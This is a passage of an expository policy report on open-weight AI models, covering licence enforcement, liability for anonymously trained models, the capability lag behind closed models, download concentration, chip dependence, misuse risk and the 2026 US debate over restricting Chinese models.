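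Nobody seems to have enforced a RAIL licence in court, and doing so would be difficult. The developer has to find out about the misuse, which may be happening on a private computer. Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Copyright may not protect weights, since a machine calculated them, and without copyright the developer has to rely on a contract that the user may never have read. BigScience had no legal existence and has disbanded, so it isn't clear who would sue over BLOOM. The injured user couldn't sue under the licence, because it is an agreement between other people.

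The scale of misuse suggests the terms deter few people who intend to break them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were small adapters for models in the Stable Diffusion family.

Licences probably have more effect on companies with lawyers. Widder and Nafus describe them as friction that makes harmful uses harder without preventing them. A hospital's legal department might decide against using BLOOM to advise patients because of its licence, even if nobody has ever sued over it. *Stronger Together* (2023) treats licences, ethical charters and technical documentation as tools that work better in combination. A hosting site can also respond to a licence breach by taking the model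 down, without going to court.

### Models with no one to name

Every party in the hypothetical could have a name and address. Suppose instead that the base model came from an open network, where anyone with suitable chips could join under an account number and software decided whose updates to use.

The nearest real example is Covenant-72B, which mostly anonymous participants trained. It took enough computation to count as a general-purpose model under the European Commission's guidelines. Those guidelines normally treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, so the provider is probably Covenant AI, which organised the run, chose the data and published the result under its own name. By the same reasoning, Hugging Face might have to answer for BLOOM.

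Holding the coordinator responsible works only if there is one. A network could let its members vote on the design, have software combine their updates, and leave the weights for a stranger to upload. The participants would have developed the model without placing it on the market, and the stranger distributing it might have had no part in its development. Regulators could treat whoever wrote the network's software as the coordinator, but that person may have left years earlier.

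It would also be hard to find out who caused a fault. In the hypothetical, the investigator compared separate files from the company, the volunteer and the converter. On a network, each round of training builds on everyone's combined updates. Removing one participant's update from round 100 would change every later round, so the investigator would have to repeat the training from that point. Even then, the investigator might find only the culprit's account number. A cloud company that rented out the chips may know who paid for them, but it would need to have kept records and be willing, or forced, to share them.

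The EU expects providers of the most capable models to do much more than give a name. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider following the Code must assign four jobs for a model with systemic risk: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and checking that these measures work. The provider's management must oversee whether the people doing these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A network with no management could not do this. The problem hasn't arisen yet, because Covenant-72B took only a twentieth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

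For now, liability for a model with no named publisher would in practice fall on the first identifiable business to use it. A host could refuse to list such models. An app firm that used one anyway would have no supplier to ask about testing before launch or to share the damages after an injury.

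## Does open development spread AI capability or concentrate it?

Open-weight models have given many people access to capable AI. But few organisations can build such models, and most of those that name their hardware use one company's chips. People who argue about whether openness spreads capability often mean different things by "capability": access to capable models, use of them, the ability to build them, or control of the chips and websites they depend on.

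### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure access is the lag between a closed model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from two to five months.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December | the best open-weight model with the first public closed model to reach its score | 93 days |
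| Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | 30 November | leading open-weight models with closed models of similar rank | 2 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Mozilla | September | average gap on Epoch AI's index of capabilities | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | September | the length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 months |

Timing explains part of the difference. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, Raschka put it 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. The lag has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has appeared, and it will drop suddenly when one does. An estimate made on a release day is therefore usually lower than an average over many months.

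The estimates also use different tests. Mozilla used METR's measurements of the task length, in the time a skilled human would need, at which a model fails half the time. It found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4 / 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as an open-weight model 4.4 months behind can. If the closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the open-weight one manages tasks of about seven hours.

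Mozilla also found that the length was doubling faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. There is little reason to expect this, because open-weight models have kept up with a fast-moving frontier for over two years without clearly gaining on it. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64.

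A similar lag between open models and the frontier can matter much more at one time than at another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but they have a point that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. K3's lag was only 35 days shorter than R1's, but K3 was far more useful because frontier models had moved on to work that companies pay for.

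### What the lag leaves out

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies widely from test to test, which an average hides. 凤凰网 reports that on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test that runs every model in the same agent software, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 70%, and the best model solved 74%. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task, less than a third of Fable 5's $13.41. But on a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most other open-weight models scored below 10%.

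Expert office work falls in between. In the comparisons Mozilla collected, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Mozilla warns that companies with models to sell ran most of these tests.

The lag is also measured only against models the public can use. Anthropic, for example, first released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best existing models than behind the best public ones, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

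Finally, few people can run the best open-weight models themselves. The best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index Mozilla uses, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. On the same index, the strongest open-weight model was only three points behind the closed leader. Most people who want that model have to pay a hosting company for it, as they would for a closed one. They still benefit because several hosts can compete to offer the same model, and customers can switch between them.

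### Whose models do people download?

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. A year earlier the United States had been ahead, with 177 million downloads to China's 97 million, but China took the lead in late July 2025.

Most of that lead comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without them, China would have about 208 million, fewer than Meta's Llama has alone. Qwen's position is largely due to its small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights or fewer had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu together. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

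Other counts give China a very different share:

| Count | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | year to March 2026 | 41% | not given |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | about 35% |

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al.) uses Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per model per day. It covers image, speech and other models as well as language models, but counts only downloads of models less than a year old. It attributes 34% of downloads to models uploaded by individual users with no known affiliation and 24% to models from international or online groups. Many models in these two categories are probably altered copies of Chinese or American ones. The account with the most downloads, at 16.4%, belongs to the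 community around LM Studio, a program for running models at home, and mostly repackages other developers' work.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites the same research project but gives a much higher Chinese share, 44.2%. That figure is based on 2.7 billion Chinese downloads, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for the whole world over five years. It probably comes from the project's public dashboard, which uses the Hub's ordinary counts and so includes repeated downloads. China is ahead of the United States in all these counts by 2025 or soon afterwards, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the method.

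### How concentrated are the downloads?

On the Hugging Face Hub, 1.5% of model repositories receive 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report. This concentration is less worrying because many of the other repositories are tests, duplicates or student exercises that were not meant for others to use.

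Another widely quoted figure seems to be a mistake. Hugging Face wrote in March that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, but Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 at least once between June 2020 and August 2025.

Longpre and colleagues tracked concentration over time with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all developers' shares. Four developers with 25% each give an index of 0.25 (4 × 0.25²), while one with 85% and three with 5% each give 0.73. Before late 2022, the index was high, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. It fell as thousands of people began adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion, then started to rise again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this may be a cycle, in which a new technology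 spreads attention across many developers and attention then concentrates on a few again.

### What a download measures

The Hub records a download when a computer requests a model's files, and the request may come from a program running unattended. Tests of the vLLM software, for instance, routinely download OPT-125M, an old and tiny Meta model. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which helps search software compare sentences, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, or about 7 million a day. It had about 300,000 downloads for each "like" on its page, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3.

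Download counts overstate the popularity of small models. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads of models whose size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. Small models are popular because they are cheap and run almost anywhere, but a company can download K3 once, copy it to a thousand servers and answer millions of questions a day. AI World, a site that publishes charts about the industry, points out that large models such as DeepSeek R1 rank much higher when repeated downloads by the same user are excluded.

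Token counts come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. In Lambert and Brand's figures for the most-used open-weight models, the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. By August, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had made seven of those eight (Mozilla).

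OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Its figures exclude people who pay OpenAI or Anthropic directly, as well as, for example, a bank that runs Qwen on its own machines. Longpre and colleagues decided against using the data, partly because it overrepresents models that customers can't easily get elsewhere.

Customers on OpenRouter switch between open-weight models quickly. Meta's models accounted for 37.4% of the open-weight text on the platform in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January, when a model that Xiaomi had released only in December already had 27.2%. A few developers dominate at any moment, but a leader can lose its position within months, which limits how much power it gains from being popular.

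In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and the obstacle respondents named most was the cost of computing. Open-weight models are clearly ahead among researchers. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one (凤凰网).

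### The argument that open AI is really closed

David Gray Widder, Signal president Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the best-known case against expecting openness to spread power, first in a 2023 working paper and then in a 2024 *Nature* article. Their central claim is that AI depends on "costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

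The paper's argument starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. A programmer with a laptop can copy an open-source program, change it and compete with its makers. Someone who downloads a model can change it too, but to build the next one they need thousands of chips, huge datasets, people to label data, and a way to reach customers. The largest companies have all four. They may even gain from openness, because outsiders improve the tools these companies use and build products that run on their clouds. The paper also argues that calling such a model open can make a concentrated industry look competitive and so help it avoid regulation.

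The rise of Chinese developers is the most obvious difficulty for this argument. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not large technology companies when they began, yet both have released models that were among the best in the world, despite having less access to advanced chips than their American rivals. Published methods helped them, and so did distillation, if the accusations that they used it are true. Other countries are trying to follow. Hugging Face reports that South Korea has named five companies to build national models, and that three Korean models were trending on the Hub at once in February 2026.

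But these newcomers needed a lot of money. Moonshot raised $2 billion in 2026. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October. Nvidia's investment is about 27 times what Ai2 will receive in an average year from its new grants, and Ai2 is one of the best-funded public-interest projects. The ability to build a model near the frontier has spread from a few American companies to a larger group of companies, mainly in two countries, but not to universities or volunteers.

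AI capability is spread unevenly, even among companies. In each of the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open-weight model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, the largest new one that an American developer built from scratch had fewer than 130 billion (华尔街见闻).

### What unaffiliated developers make

Individuals have gained a much larger share of downloads, and supporters of open models often cite this as evidence that power is spreading. Longpre and colleagues give the figures by year for the most popular models:

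| Who published the model | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |

Most of the change in individuals' share came in 2023, when people were making new styles and characters for Stable Diffusion. The share has hardly moved since 2024. Individuals also mostly adapt companies' models. A volunteer who prepares a 4-bit version of Qwen has real influence, because they decide which version many people will run, but they can't make Alibaba release another Qwen model.

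The sizes of the models people download also suggest a divide. Between 2023 and 2025, the average size rose from 827 million parameters to 20.8 billion, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of users with expensive hardware have moved to much larger models.

Widder, Whittaker and West still seem mostly right about the ability to build models, but their argument is weaker on what people can do without building one. A hospital with the weights of a good model can run it privately, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, even though the hospital could never train the model itself.

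### Dependence on Nvidia and on the Hub

Developers don't disclose the training hardware for about half of the leading models on the Hub. Nvidia's chips account for 41.6% of all the leading models, up slightly from 40.8% in June (凤凰网). If hardware is disclosed for half of the models, Nvidia's share of that half is more than four-fifths. Hundreds of organisations can publish models and still depend on one supplier and on the governments that decide where it may sell.

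This dependence on Nvidia could weaken. AMD is adapting open-weight models to its own chips, and Hugging Face reports that Chinese developers now release models with explicit support for Chinese-made chips. Alibaba has invested in chips designed for running models. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so a developer may be able to replace Nvidia's chips for running models long before it can replace them for training.

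Most open models also pass through a single website, Hugging Face, which can remove a model, limit how fast people download it or change what it charges for storage. In an agreement with the company in August, Ai2 got more storage and an exemption from the site's usual limits on download speed, without which its largest datasets would have been slow to download. A smaller project might not be offered the same terms.

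The Hub would still be much easier to replace than Nvidia, because anyone can copy a model's files to another site but nobody can copy a chip factory that way. Alibaba already runs a rival to the Hub, ModelScope. If Hugging Face closed, the most popular weights would survive on thousands of machines, but people would lose the model cards, discussions and links between models, which would take time to rebuild elsewhere.

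### Does spreading capability also spread harm?

If open weights spread capability, they also spread it to people who will misuse it. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the public will probably have an open-weight model with a similar ability a few months later, and anyone will be able to remove its safeguards. That lag gives people worried about misuse some warning.

Cost keeps out fewer people than one might expect. Renting enough servers to run Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight costs about $1,150 a day at $2 per chip-hour, which would be hard for a teenager to pay but not for a criminal gang.

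How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Most deepfake pornography needs only small image models that have been public for years, so withholding a new language model would not reduce it. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers, and open weights are particularly useful to organisations that can't send their code to an outside company. Attackers still have an advantage at first, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to fix them all.

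Biological weapons are the hardest case for supporters of openness. If one person uses a model to help make a pathogen, a million others with the same model can't use it to stop an outbreak the way a company can use it to repair its software. Zuckerberg's claim that a balance of power makes everyone safer seems reasonable for companies and governments, which can watch each other and have a lot to lose. It applies poorly to a small group that wants to cause harm and doesn't expect to be identified.

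It is not clear how close open-weight models are to making such an attack much easier. In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss for misuse and found little added risk, but the best open-weight models have improved greatly since then. This uncertainty is a reason to test models before release and withhold any that fail. It is a weaker reason to restrict open weights in general, since nearly all uses of them have nothing to do with pathogens.

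### The American debate over Chinese models

Between July and October 2026, Americans debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, and accusations of distillation grew over the following weeks. Some in the industry feared that the Commerce Department would put the developers on its Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting technology to them. A listing would have hurt the developers, but would not by itself have stopped Americans from downloading their models.

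On the day of K3's release, 华尔街见闻 reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and others had signed a joint letter supporting open models. Nvidia and Microsoft both had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft was soon in talks about hosting K3. In September, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the previous six weeks.

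David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that if companies defended themselves against distillation, the government would have less need to step in. Anthropic gave this view some support in October. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, the company said new defences had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

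Members of Congress turned to a narrower target, what the government itself buys:

| Measure | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exports to the listed developers | no action by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them | introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Defense Department use of models from ten or more Chinese companies, and of models derived from them | still a proposal in mid-October |
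| Commerce Department chip rule | Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips | in force since 16 November |

The two bills would reach well beyond Chinese companies. The FIREWALL Act, introduced by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota, would bar an American firm from selling a federal agency a product it had built on Qwen. The Act makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Senate's version covers any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. That would include most of the very large models that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026.

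Other cases would be hard to decide. Kimi generated some of Inkling's early training data, but whether that makes Inkling "substantially derived" from Kimi depends on how much the data mattered, which even Thinking Machines may not know. A contractor that wanted to comply would also have to rely on the tags and model cards on the Hub, where uploaders often leave out a model's origins.

These bills would at least apply to buyers the government can identify and check. A general ban on Chinese weights would have to reach everyone who already has a copy. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

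Chips are the clearest chokepoint, and the US government tightened its controls on them in November. It had already banned sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has finished considering public comments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous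 export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The rule doesn't affect models that are already public. At the end of November, Chinese models still held most of the top places on the Hub, which an American company runs. If the rule works, it will slow the training of the next ones, which will also affect American users of Kimi and Qwen. The strongest American alternative on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless American developers close that gap, restricting Chinese models would leave people who need open weights with weaker ones and give some of them a reason to go back to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.
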